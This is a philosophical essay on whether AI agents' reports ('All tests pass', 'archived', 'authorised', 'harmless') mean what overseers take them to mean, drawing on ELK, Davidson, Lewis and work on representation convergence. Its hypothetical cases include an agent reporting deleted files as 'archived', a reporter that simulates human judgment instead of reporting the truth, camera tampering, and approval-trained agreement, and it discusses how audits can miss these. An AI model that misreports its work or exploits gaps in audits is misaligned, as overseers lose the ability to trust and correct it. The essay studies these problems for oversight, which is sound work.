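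A scorer with a time limit could produce a grue-like phrase without anyone intending it. Suppose the scorer used in reward training waits ten minutes for the tests and, if they are still running, gives full marks to any code that compiles. The agent might learn to write "All tests pass" when the tests finish within ten minutes and all pass, or when they take longer and the code compiles. If every run the overseer has checked finished within ten minutes, the record fits this reading and the ordinary one equally well.

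### Two reporters for one diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a problem of this kind with a much less contrived rival reading. An AI system controls the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The system includes a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show next from its view so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

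Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos would look good too. But the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict those videos correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder cases.

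This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into English. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, as it might, the translator would look up where the diamond is and check whether that point lies inside the vault. A human simulator infers what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted video and the actions.

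| Situation | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens with a photograph | The cover-up, then a diamond | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes the diamond after an undetectable hack | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

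The training cases all resemble the first three rows. For a case c, D(c) is the translator's answer, H(c) is the simulator's, and Y(c) is the answer that the person preparing the training data writes down. That person judges by the video and the actions, so Y(c) = H(c). In the cases chosen for training, people also get the answer right, so H(c) = D(c), assuming the predictor has it right too. Both reporters then match every training answer, so neither has any error for training to penalise. If people occasionally make mistakes, Y(c) in those cases still equals H(c) but not D(c), so training favours the simulator.

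When the human simulator answers that the diamond is there, the answer signals that a viewer would think so. The meaning has shifted in the sense that matters to an overseer, because the answer no longer depends on where the diamond is. One could also say that the sentence keeps its public meaning and is false in the last row. This is closer to the description given by Christiano and colleagues, who look for cases where a system gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the right information. The two descriptions are compatible, because the sentence is false under its public meaning and its role in the model explains why the system produced it.

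More varied training data would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then writes down the correct answer. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would make errors on these cases, but one that simulates a viewer careful enough to check for every trick a person could devise would not. It would fail only on a trick that relied on something no person understands, such as an unknown way to corrupt a computer's memory, and nobody could write the correct answer for that case. They then let the operator learn from AI assistants, and find a similar gap wherever the predictor's knowledge exceeds what the assistants can explain.

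These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, but they think a reporter trained on easy questions might well turn out honest. Still, good answers in training don't show which reporter one has. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a check that uses two worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both. A reporter that gives different answers must be using something besides the video, although it could still be using the wrong thing.

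### What 3,000 clean checks establish

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 uses of "All tests pass" at random from an agent's log, reruns the tests each time, and finds that they always pass. Let p be the share of all such uses in which the ordinary reading would have misled the overseer. The chance that 3,000 random draws contain no such use is (1 − p)^3000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

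(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

So the auditor can put the rate below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have had less than a one in twenty chance of producing a clean result. For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same bound, so a bound of 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks. A rate just below 0.1% can still matter, because an agent that writes the phrase a million times a year could mislead its overseer almost a thousand times.

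The bound covers only the kinds of case that the auditor drew from, and it can be much weaker for a small group among them. If 30 of the 3,000 runs took more than ten minutes, the bound for slow runs alone is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. If none did, the number of relevant checks is zero. Since (1 − p)^0 = 1 whatever p is, the audit is compatible with any rate at all, including 100%. Now suppose that slow runs make up 2% of next month's work. The bound for the month as a whole is then

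0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

which is about twenty times the figure from the audit, and nearly all of it comes from a kind of case that nobody checked.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor's check would expose a misleading use, as rerunning the tests does. In the vault example, an auditor who judged the reporter's answers by watching the video would find no errors if the reporter were a human simulator, however many cases they checked.

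A system that searches for plans also creates a difficulty, because the plans it carries out are not a random sample of those it considers. Suppose one plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera and gives a perfect picture. An audit of 3,000 random plans would miss all such plans about 74% of the time, but the SmartVault's search would tend to pick them because they look best. The error rate could then be close to 100% among the plans the system uses, even if it is tiny among all possible plans.

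### Natural latents

A common reply to all these puzzles is that learners favour the same categories as we do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. They conclude that a baby must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before hearing the word. If AI systems narrow down the candidates similarly, an overseer can dismiss most grue-like readings without testing them. The idea resembles reference magnetism, except that here the preference for natural categories belongs to learners, where one can measure it.

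Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains them with a latent, a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly, in the way one might explain a long series of dice rolls by the bias of the die. Write A for Alice's latent and B for Bob's. The theorem assumes

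- agreement on observables: both models give the same probabilities P(X₁, X₂);
- mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A), and likewise for B.

Mediation means that once the latent's value is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies

- redundancy: A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so that either observation alone is enough to work out A.

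Alice can guarantee that A is a function of B, whatever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if A is natural.

To prove one direction, suppose A is natural and fix a value of B. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). By redundancy, both of these equal A, so A is independent of itself and can take only one value. Each value of B therefore determines the value of A. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as a latent, because X₁ is constant once its value is fixed, and a constant is independent of X₂. If A is a function of every latent Bob could choose, it must be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, and together these two requirements are redundancy.

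Temperature in a gas is one of their examples. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and given it, the detailed motions in two separated portions are roughly independent. The theorem allows for such small errors. The results of a project's tests can also be a natural latent. Suppose two separate computers run the same tests on the same code. Either log shows which tests passed, and given that, the remaining details, such as exact timings, are unrelated. Any agent that predicts both logs, and has a latent that fully accounts for what they share, must represent in some form which tests passed.

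The theorem answers one kind of worry about alien concepts, but not the grue problem, because it assumes that the agents already agree about the observables. A gemologist who expects green emeralds after t and one who expects blue ones don't agree, so the theorem implies nothing about their concepts. It is relevant to rivals like Quine's two physical theories, which predict the same observations by different means. Even then, a natural latent may not exist, since two observations can be related without sharing any quantity that one can work out from either alone.

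Wentworth and Lorell also leave open which words correspond to which latents. An agent might represent the test results accurately and still write "All tests pass" whenever the code compiles.

### Do AI systems converge on the same concepts?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks with different designs and training data are coming to represent the world in the same way. A network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers. The numbers in two networks have no common scale, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network places close together. For each item i, let N₁(i) be the k items whose vectors lie nearest to it in one network, and N₂(i) the k nearest in the other. Then

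similarity = the average over all items of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that the two networks agree on all the neighbours. Huh and colleagues gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, even though the two kinds of model had learned from such different material. The highest score was only 0.16, though. With ten neighbours per item, that would be one or two in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

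Of the several explanations they offer for the trend, simplicity bears most directly on grue. Many networks could fit the same data, but training tends to find simple solutions, and they suggest this tendency grows stronger in larger models. A network that represents emeralds as green until t and blue afterwards needs an extra switch that the data doesn't require, so training is unlikely to produce one.

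Simplicity gives much less protection against the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, reasoning that a translator needs only a kind of dictionary while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, while the translator's grows with the gap between the predictor's concepts and ours, so the simulator may be simpler when the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computing time, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they couldn't show that this would be enough.

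Several papers from 2026 dispute how much convergence there is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer vectors produce more chance similarity, and networks with more layers have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions went with the wrong pictures, and measured how high the scores still were. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared from measures that compare all the distances at once, but agreement about near neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that this agreement is about which items are close and doesn't extend to how far apart they are.

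Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the correction may have removed too much. In one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute such reversals to taking the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that the question of whether models converge on the overall arrangement is still open. All sides accept that models share some local structure, which makes very foreign categories less likely.

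Shared structure may also come from sources other than the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that they are alike mainly in how they process input. The resemblance was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, so part of the similarity must come from the models' common design. Two models can therefore process the sentence "The transfer is authorised" in much the same way and draw different conclusions from it.

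*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs both when an animal sees a horse and when it sees a cow in bad light, the state might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow in bad light". Finding the same state in a second animal doesn't settle which of these it represents. Similarly, two agents might share a state that occurs both when the tests pass and when slow code compiles, and their agreement would not make it a representation of passing tests.

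The most impressive evidence of shared structure comes from translation. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between two models' text embeddings, which are vectors assigned to whole passages so that similar passages get similar vectors. The training data never paired the two models' embeddings of the same passage, so the translator lacked the shared occasions available to Quine's linguist, who could see the rabbit when someone said "Gavagai". Training instead favoured translations that another network could not tell from real embeddings, that returned to the starting point when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between passages.

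Jha and colleagues tested whether each translation was closer to the right embedding than to any other candidate, usually out of 8,192. On questions with answers from Wikipedia, the kind of text used in training, the translators succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time, excluding a model trained partly on images. On hospital records, some pairs of closely related models stayed at 100%, but accuracy for translation from a model called GTR to one called E5 fell from 84% to 1%. The average similarity between the GTR translations and their targets barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. The correct record still ranked far better than chance, so the translator had kept the general topic and lost the details. An overseer who had audited this translator only on Wikipedia text would have had no warning of the drop in accuracy.

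The evidence comparing models with people is patchier. Huh and colleagues report that language models arrange colours much as human vision does, after learning only from which words occur together. *Asking without Telling* (2020) used a simple classifier to sort the internal vectors of two early language models, BERT and ELMo, into groups that nobody had named in advance. Some groups matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others cut across the standard labels, for instance by separating large numbers from small ones. People can easily understand that distinction, so the result shows a difference in emphasis more than an alien concept. But Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that large models do some of their thinking with concepts that have no short explanation in human terms.

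### "Authorised" and "harmful"

These experiments deal with pictures, colours, names and the topics of passages. None of them tests whether a model applies "authorised" or "harmful" to the same cases as people do. Agreement about which cases are similar wouldn't show this either, since two systems can agree that a payment closely resembles other payments to contractors and disagree about whether anyone authorised it.

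Suppose the payroll agent writes, "This transfer is authorised." An overseer will take this to mean that someone with the power to approve the transfer did so. During training, the payment software blocked every transfer that lacked approval, so the agent may have learned to use the word for any transfer that the software lets through. The two readings differ when someone sets up the software incorrectly and it lets through a transfer that nobody approved. Both categories are simple and useful for prediction, unlike grue, and programmers already use "authorised" for what a system permits. A shared preference for natural categories therefore gives the overseer no reason to expect one reading over the other.

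The conditions for a natural latent suggest which parts of the word's meaning are safer. An approval that leaves traces in several places, such as a signed form and an entry in the accounts, comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, and an agent that predicts those records well will probably represent the approval. But there may be no record of whether last year's approval covers a new kind of transfer. That depends on how people interpret their own rules, and they may not have decided yet.

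"Harmful" is harder still, because two agents can predict exactly the same consequences of an action and disagree about whether it is harmful if they weigh those consequences differently. Training strongly pushes a language model to learn what people call harmful, since this helps it predict human text and, in reward training, human ratings. What people call harmful matches what is actually harmful as long as people can see the consequences. When they can't, a model that has learned the human category will, like the human simulator, call an action harmless if people would mistakenly judge it so. Every model that learns from human judgments could converge on this category, so agreement among several models that an action is harmless would be poor evidence that it is.

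Convergence therefore supports the ordinary reading of words like "file" and "test" fairly well in familiar situations. It gives less support for "authorised", and only for the part of its meaning that records cover. It gives little support for "harmful" when people would misjudge what happened, which is when an overseer most needs the word. An overseer can rely less on such words by asking the agent for details, such as who approved the transfer, when, and for what amount, and checking each answer against the accounts.

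## Does the principle of charity secure the right reading?

If an overseer asks who approved a transfer, the agent answers in more words, and those could have shifted in meaning too. The overseer has to take some of the agent's language at face value in order to check the rest. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that every interpreter has to do this, because we can't understand others at all unless we follow the principle of charity and read them as mostly right and mostly consistent. If he is right, nobody could understand a system's language and also find the system wrong about nearly everything. That would be reassuring, but an overseer usually worries about a few particular words.

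### What the interpreter observes

In radical interpretation, Davidson's version of Quine's thought experiment, the interpreter starts like Quine's linguist, with no knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs. But where the linguist pairs foreign sentences with English ones, the interpreter uses English to state the circumstances in which each foreign sentence is true. The evidence is still the speaker's behaviour in observable situations. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson lets the interpreter assume that the speaker holds certain sentences to be true before knowing what they mean.

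Suppose a man called Kurt sometimes says "Es regnet". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes a procedure that would go like this for Kurt:

- Observation: Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at noon on Saturday.
- Generalisation: Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at any time t if and only if it is raining near him at t.
- Interpretation: "Es regnet", when Kurt says it at t, is true if and only if it is raining near him at t.

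The generalisation is ordinary induction from many observations. The interpretation also requires inferring what is true from what Kurt accepts, on the assumption that he is usually right about the rain.

A language has infinitely many sentences, so the interpreter can't work out the meaning of each one separately. Davidson adapts a method from the logician Alfred Tarski, in which a finite set of rules for words and their combinations gives the truth conditions of every sentence. For example, if "Schnee" refers to snow and "ist weiss" is true of white things, then "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

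Unfortunately, it is also correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green. Davidson has two replies. First, a theory that produced this result would need a strange rule, perhaps that "Schnee" refers to grass, and the rule would fail when people pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee". Second, the interpreter's statements must work as laws, so they must also hold in circumstances that have not arisen. The statement about grass does not, because if snow were black and grass still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false.

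### The argument against massive error

Kurt accepts "Es regnet" partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. Davidson calls this acceptance "the vector of two forces". An interpreter who knew what the sentence meant could infer Kurt's belief from his acceptance, and one who knew the belief could use his acceptance to help work out the meaning. At the start the interpreter knows neither, so for all they know, "Es regnet" could mean "It is sunny" and Kurt could be mistaking rain for sunshine.

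Charity breaks the circle by provisionally filling in the speaker's beliefs. The interpreter first assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically (coherence). If Kurt accepts a compound sentence exactly when he accepts both of its parts, the word that joins them probably means "and". The interpreter also assumes that Kurt believes what the interpreter would believe in his place, especially about things they can both see (correspondence). The interpreter can then work out meanings, and go back and correct some of those assumptions about Kurt's beliefs.

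Davidson's case against massive error goes roughly as follows:

1. The interpreter's basic evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when.
2. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both its meaning and the speaker's beliefs.
3. With no assumption about the beliefs, the evidence would therefore fit almost any meanings, so the interpreter has to make one.
4. The interpreter can only start from their own view of what is true and what follows from what.
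5. An interpretation that works will therefore find the speaker right, by the interpreter's standards, about most things.
6. If no interpretation works, the interpreter has no reason to think that the speaker has beliefs or is saying anything.
7. So nobody could have good reason to think that a speaker has beliefs and that most of them are false.

The sixth premise comes from a 1973 paper by Davidson. *Davidson: Radical Interpretation*, an anonymous online exposition of that paper, treats the premise as a rule about evidence. On this reading, if dolphins had beliefs too different from ours for us to translate, we would have no grounds to call them rational or to deny that they are, and the premise supports the conclusion stated above. Davidson also wanted the stronger conclusion that belief is "in its nature veridical" (quoted in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*). The seven steps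 don't establish this, because an interpreter and a speaker could agree with each other and both be wrong.

The weaker conclusion rules out the wholesale misunderstanding an overseer might fear, but it depends heavily on the word "most". Piers Rawling asks which beliefs have to be true, in what proportion, and whether that proportion can be quantified. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 statements in a week, and the only false ones are the 12 that contain the word "archived". The agent is still right 99.88% of the time. This is consistent with Davidson's view that we can identify an error only against a background of agreement, but an overseer who has lost 12 files might still be troubled by it.

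### Lewis's wider evidence

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, poses a similar problem about a man called Karl but gives the interpreter every physical fact about him. These include the state of each particle in his body, his whole physical history, and how he would behave in situations that never arise. Lewis asks how the physical facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means, to the extent that anything does, rather than how anyone could find out what he means.

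An AI system's developer is closer to having such evidence than any psychologist, because the developer can record every number the model computes. Interpreting those numbers is harder, though David Chalmers has proposed inferring a model's beliefs and goals from its mechanisms. Even someone with all the physical facts would need principles that connect them to beliefs and meanings, and Lewis proposes six.

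| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he should, given his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of the people he talks to |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences |
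| Manifestation | What he would say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether one states them in his language or ours |

Lewis complains that Davidson's method makes no use of truthfulness or rationalization, and so leaves too little room for language as a social practice and for what people's other actions reveal about their beliefs. Lewis would first work out a speaker's beliefs and desires from everything the speaker does, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then work out meanings. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Davidson says that a fuller theory would also consider which sentences speakers wish were true or intend to make true, and so would take account of their desires and plans.

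Lewis is also careful about what charity asks for. A crude version would give Karl as many of our own beliefs as possible, even ones he has had no opportunity to form. In the better version, there is some method f of learning from evidence such that

f(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

f(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

If Karl has had misleading evidence, the interpreter should expect him to have made the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence. The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a similar rule in 1973, the principle of humanity, which favours interpretations on which speakers make errors we can understand. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, treats charity as a special case of a rule to attribute beliefs that one can explain, and argues that the two rules coincide in practice early in an investigation. Davidson also allows for explicable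 error, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is misleading to describe his principle as maximising agreement.

The crude and the careful version can give different readings in the SmartVault from the previous section. Suppose a human guard watches a hacked camera feed and says, "The diamond is there." An interpreter who only wanted the guard to be right could read this as "The screen shows a diamond." Under the principle of humanity, the sentence keeps its usual meaning and the guard has made a mistake anyone would make.

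### An agent that writes "archived"

Suppose an agent tidying a company's shared drive deletes 40 files and reports each one as "archived". An interpreter who wants the agent's statements to be true will conclude that "archived" means "deleted". On the ordinary reading, all 40 reports are false, and the agent is either mistaken about what happened to the files or deceiving the user.

Davidson discusses a similar case. Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position, but if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they more probably use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. We often reinterpret words this way to avoid attributing implausible beliefs to the speaker.

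For the agent, the interpreter can get more evidence by watching what it does next.

| Situation | "Archived" means "deleted" | The agent is mistaken | The agent is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for an archived file back | It replies that the file no longer exists | It searches the archive and finds nothing | It makes an excuse or invents a replacement |
| It moves a file into real storage | It uses another word | It writes "archived" | It writes "archived" |
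| It plans how to use the company's storage | It counts the deleted file's space as free | It counts the file as still taking up space | It plans as if the space were free but reports that the file is stored |
| It reads that its command erases files | It carries on as before | It corrects its reports and stops using the command | It keeps quiet unless someone is likely to notice |
| The user says that deleting files is fine | It still writes "archived" | It still writes "archived" | It has no reason left to avoid "deleted" |

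No single row is conclusive, because a deceptive agent might behave like a mistaken one when it expects a check. The storage plan is probably the hardest to fake, because an agent that plans around the wrong amount of space will eventually run out or leave some unused. Moving a file into real storage also tests a reading that is not in the table, that "archived" means "no longer in the shared folder". An agent that used the word this way would write it for both stored and deleted files, but would not search the archive for a file it had deleted.

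We could also ask the agent to archive a copy of something unimportant. If the shift affects how the agent reads "archive" as well as how it writes it, the agent will delete the copy. It would then read a user's instruction to archive the contracts and never delete them as contradictory.

The agent's history matters as well. If the software has a button marked "Archive" that erases files, a careful person could make the same mistake, so the principle of humanity favours reading the report as an error. If the software displays "File permanently erased" after each use, an error is hard to explain. A scorer in reward training who disliked reports of deleted files may also have made the agent more likely to write "archived" after deleting them. That would help to explain the reports under either of the other two readings, so the interpreter would still need the tests.

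Davidson thought that such questions sometimes have no answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue", or she may mean blue and have a false belief about emeralds, and for Davidson no fact determines which description is right. That is plausible only if both descriptions fit everything she would say and do. If she also calls grass and green paint "blue", a false belief about emeralds explains little of her use of the word. The readings of "archived" predict different events, and they call for different responses: agreeing on a definition, repairing the software, or taking away the agent's permission to delete.

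### Revising meanings in mid-conversation

People change their interpretations of words all the time, often without noticing. *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (Davidson, 1986) takes its title from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play who says the phrase when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her hearers notice that something is wrong because the usual meaning would be absurd, and they work out what she meant from the similar sound of the words.

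Davidson describes this with two theories. A hearer's prior theory is how the hearer is prepared to interpret the speaker before a remark, and the passing theory is how the hearer actually interprets it. For someone who has just met Mrs Malaprop, "epitaph" means an inscription on a tomb in the prior theory, but it means "epithet" in the passing theory, which also affects how the hearer interprets other sentences. Communication succeeds when speaker and hearer share the passing theory, even if their prior theories are different.

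Ordinary speakers, like comic characters, need a passing theory. Every new nickname or newly named boat adds to it. Davidson concludes that shared rules learned in advance are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a remark. People arrive at a passing theory by "wit, luck, and wisdom", along with what they already know of the language and of how others make themselves understood. This can seem to imply that an overseer need not worry about shifts in meaning, since hearers adjust to them so easily.

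But Mrs Malaprop's hearers know that they have something to adjust to, and in the boat example the ketch is in plain view. "Archived" makes sense in a report about old files, so a user who sees only the report and has not looked for the files has no reason to revise the prior theory.

Speakers can also give a word a new meaning only if they expect their audience to have enough clues to understand it. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty claims that "glory" means "a nice knockdown argument" because he chooses that meaning. According to Davidson, he can't mean this, because he knows that Alice has no way to understand him. By contrast, the philosopher Keith Donnellan could end a reply to a critic with "There's glory for you" and mean it in Humpty Dumpty's sense, because the critic had brought up the passage and readers would recognise it.

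This counts against saying that "archived" means "deleted" in reports to a user who has no clue to the new use. Lewis's principle of truthfulness gives the same result, since the user does not read the word and come to believe that a file is gone. The result would be different if the agent reported to other agents that all treated "archived" files as gone. They would share a passing theory, and a person reading their messages would be like someone overhearing a conversation. A chain of thought is even further from Davidson's examples, because the model may be writing for no audience.

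Smith (2017), in *Speaker meaning, utterance meaning and radical interpretation*, points out that Davidson's argument requires Mrs Malaprop's words themselves to have a non-standard meaning. Someone who thinks conventions fix word meanings can reply that she means something non-standard while her words keep their public meaning. An overseer can accept either description, as with the reporter's false answers in the SmartVault.

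### When training rewards agreement

We can interpret Kurt because the rain makes him say "Es regnet". Developers train many AI systems partly on which responses people prefer, and people may prefer to hear that they are right. An overseer therefore learns less from such a system's agreement than from Kurt's.

The odds formula from the first section shows how much less. Suppose an overseer presents ten plans and asks whether each one is harmless. A model that uses "harmless" in the ordinary sense agrees with the overseer 95% of the time, and a model with a certain shifted use agrees 50% of the time. If the answers are independent of one another, ten agreements multiply the odds in favour of the ordinary use by

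(0.95 / 0.50)^10 ≈ 613

Now suppose that training for approval has taught the second model which answers overseers like, so that it agrees 93% of the time. Ten agreements then multiply the odds by

(0.95 / 0.93)^10 ≈ 1.24

which is almost no evidence at all.

Davidson could answer that this is a problem with the evidence, not with charity. The interpreter needs to know which sentences a speaker holds true, and an answer given to please someone doesn't show that. The overseer can instead test cases where the true answer and the pleasing one differ, for example by asking about a harmful plan while pretending not to see the harm. This is a good answer, but it makes charity somewhat less reassuring. Interpretation is supposed to start from agreement, and here the overseer has to discount agreement until they know what causes it.

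The principle of charity may even favour a reading other than the ordinary one. Suppose the tests show that the system calls a plan harmless exactly when reviewers would approve of it, including when the reviewers are wrong. Reading "harmless" as "reviewers would approve" makes the system right every time, while the ordinary reading makes it wrong whenever the reviewers are. The principle of humanity might favour the ordinary reading if the system had only the reviewers' evidence and made the same mistakes. If it had better evidence and acted on it elsewhere, a lack of evidence would not explain its mistakes. In either case, the overseer should expect the system to keep calling plans harmless exactly when reviewers would approve of them.

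### The overseer's own language as a foreign one

People reading English rarely think of themselves as interpreters. An overseer who sees "archived" assumes the file is in the archive without considering what else the word might mean. Davidson would not count this habit as an application of charity. He held that interpretation is "domestic as well as foreign" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and that the only difference is that we usually have more information about people who speak our own language. An AI system's familiar words can make it seem that we have this information when we don't.

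Davidson imagines being a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to stop talking about feelings and thoughts and to talk about states of the body instead. People adopt the new phrases, but the minister can't tell from this whether they have changed what they talk about, since they may be using the new phrases to mean what the old words for feelings meant. Davidson concludes that keeping an old vocabulary is not, by itself, evidence that its meaning has stayed the same or that it has changed. Similarly, a developer who requires a model to use English can't tell from this alone whether the model's words have their usual meanings.

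The Davidsonian advice is to treat an important word as if it were foreign, by collecting the occasions on which the system uses it, finding what they have in common, and comparing that with what an English speaker would expect. Nobody could do this for every word, and it would be pointless for most, but it makes sense for words like "archived", "authorised" and "harmless", where an overseer's decisions depend on what the word means.

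Using another AI system as the interpreter doesn't avoid the problem. Davidson considers a language, Plutonian, that we can translate only through another, Saturnian. If a Saturnian tells us what a Plutonian has said, we have to ask how we know that the Saturnian is translating, and whether we have understood the Saturnian. The same questions arise for a model that developers train to explain another model's reasoning.

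### Charity without beliefs

The discussion so far has assumed that AI systems have beliefs, which is disputed. Davidson's argument starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, so it doesn't apply to a model if the model holds nothing true. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* notes that he also claimed only creatures in communication with others can have thoughts. Whether a chatbot meets this condition depends partly on whether its text means anything.

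One response is to use charity as a method of prediction. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, points out that we can describe a language model as having beliefs and intentions to try to predict its reactions, without claiming that it really has any. Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Koťátko prefers to see how much we can explain without such terms, and suggests that people's fluent talk may sometimes rely on automatisms in much the same way. The tests for "archived" work under either approach, because replacing "the agent believes that the file is gone" with "the agent plans as if the file were gone" doesn't change the predictions.

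The argument that agreement has to be widespread fails. It depended on the idea that anything with beliefs must be largely rational, but a system that we merely describe as having beliefs might be rational in some situations and not in others. Lewis says that our ordinary theory of persons includes an empirical claim, that nearly every human being has some set of beliefs, desires and meanings that fits the theory's principles. Long experience with people supports this claim. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems, and some may not fit. For example, an agent might count a deleted file's space as free, then search the archive for that file an hour later. Lewis allows that where no interpretation satisfies all the principles, several may be equally good compromises. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

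In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admits that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were a unique being rather than a member of a kind. This revision raises a further difficulty for AI, because Karl's kind is obvious but an agent's isn't. The agent's use of "archived" looks like an aberration if we group it with all language models that learned from human text, but normal if we group it with the thousands of copies that came out of the same reward training.

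### A presumption about each word

Charity guarantees only that an interpretable system will be mostly right under a good interpretation. It doesn't guarantee that the ordinary English reading is that interpretation. An interpreter could satisfy charity by giving "archived" its usual meaning and accepting that the system made an error, or by giving the word a new meaning that makes the system's statement true.

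Charity is more useful as a method. The overseer looks for a reading on which the system's words and actions make sense together, and treats an unexplained error as a reason to reconsider the reading. In another essay, Davidson calls it an "unavoidable presumption" that speakers usually know what they mean. A presumption stands until there is evidence against it, and the ordinary reading of an AI system's English seems to deserve that status. But charity alone doesn't supply the presumption in favour of the ordinary English reading, which comes from the system having learned its words from people.

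The presumption is also stronger for some words than for others. The agent on the shared drive uses "file" in thousands of sentences, and if it meant something else by the word, its commands would constantly fail. It has used "archived" 40 times, and if it meant something else by that word, nothing would go wrong until somebody asked for one of those files.

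## Do a model's words inherit their meaning from ours?

AI systems learn the word "archived" from texts in which people use it for files they have put into storage, so the ordinary reading is probably right. Some philosophers, called externalists, think the speaker's history and community also help determine what a word refers to, along with what is in the speaker's head. If externalism applies to AI systems, "archived" could keep its usual meaning in an agent's report even when the agent uses it for files it has deleted.

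### Peano, water and arthritis

Saul Kripke's version of externalism starts with names. Somebody names a thing, and the name passes from speaker to speaker along what Kripke calls a chain of communication. Words for kinds of things work similarly. In Cappelen and Dever's example from *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a speaker can use "zebra" to talk about zebras by belonging to a chain that began with zebras, even if it began before the speaker was born.

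The chain can lead to a different person from the one the speaker's beliefs describe. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Even so, Luke has written something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same words, the trail wouldn't be about anyone.

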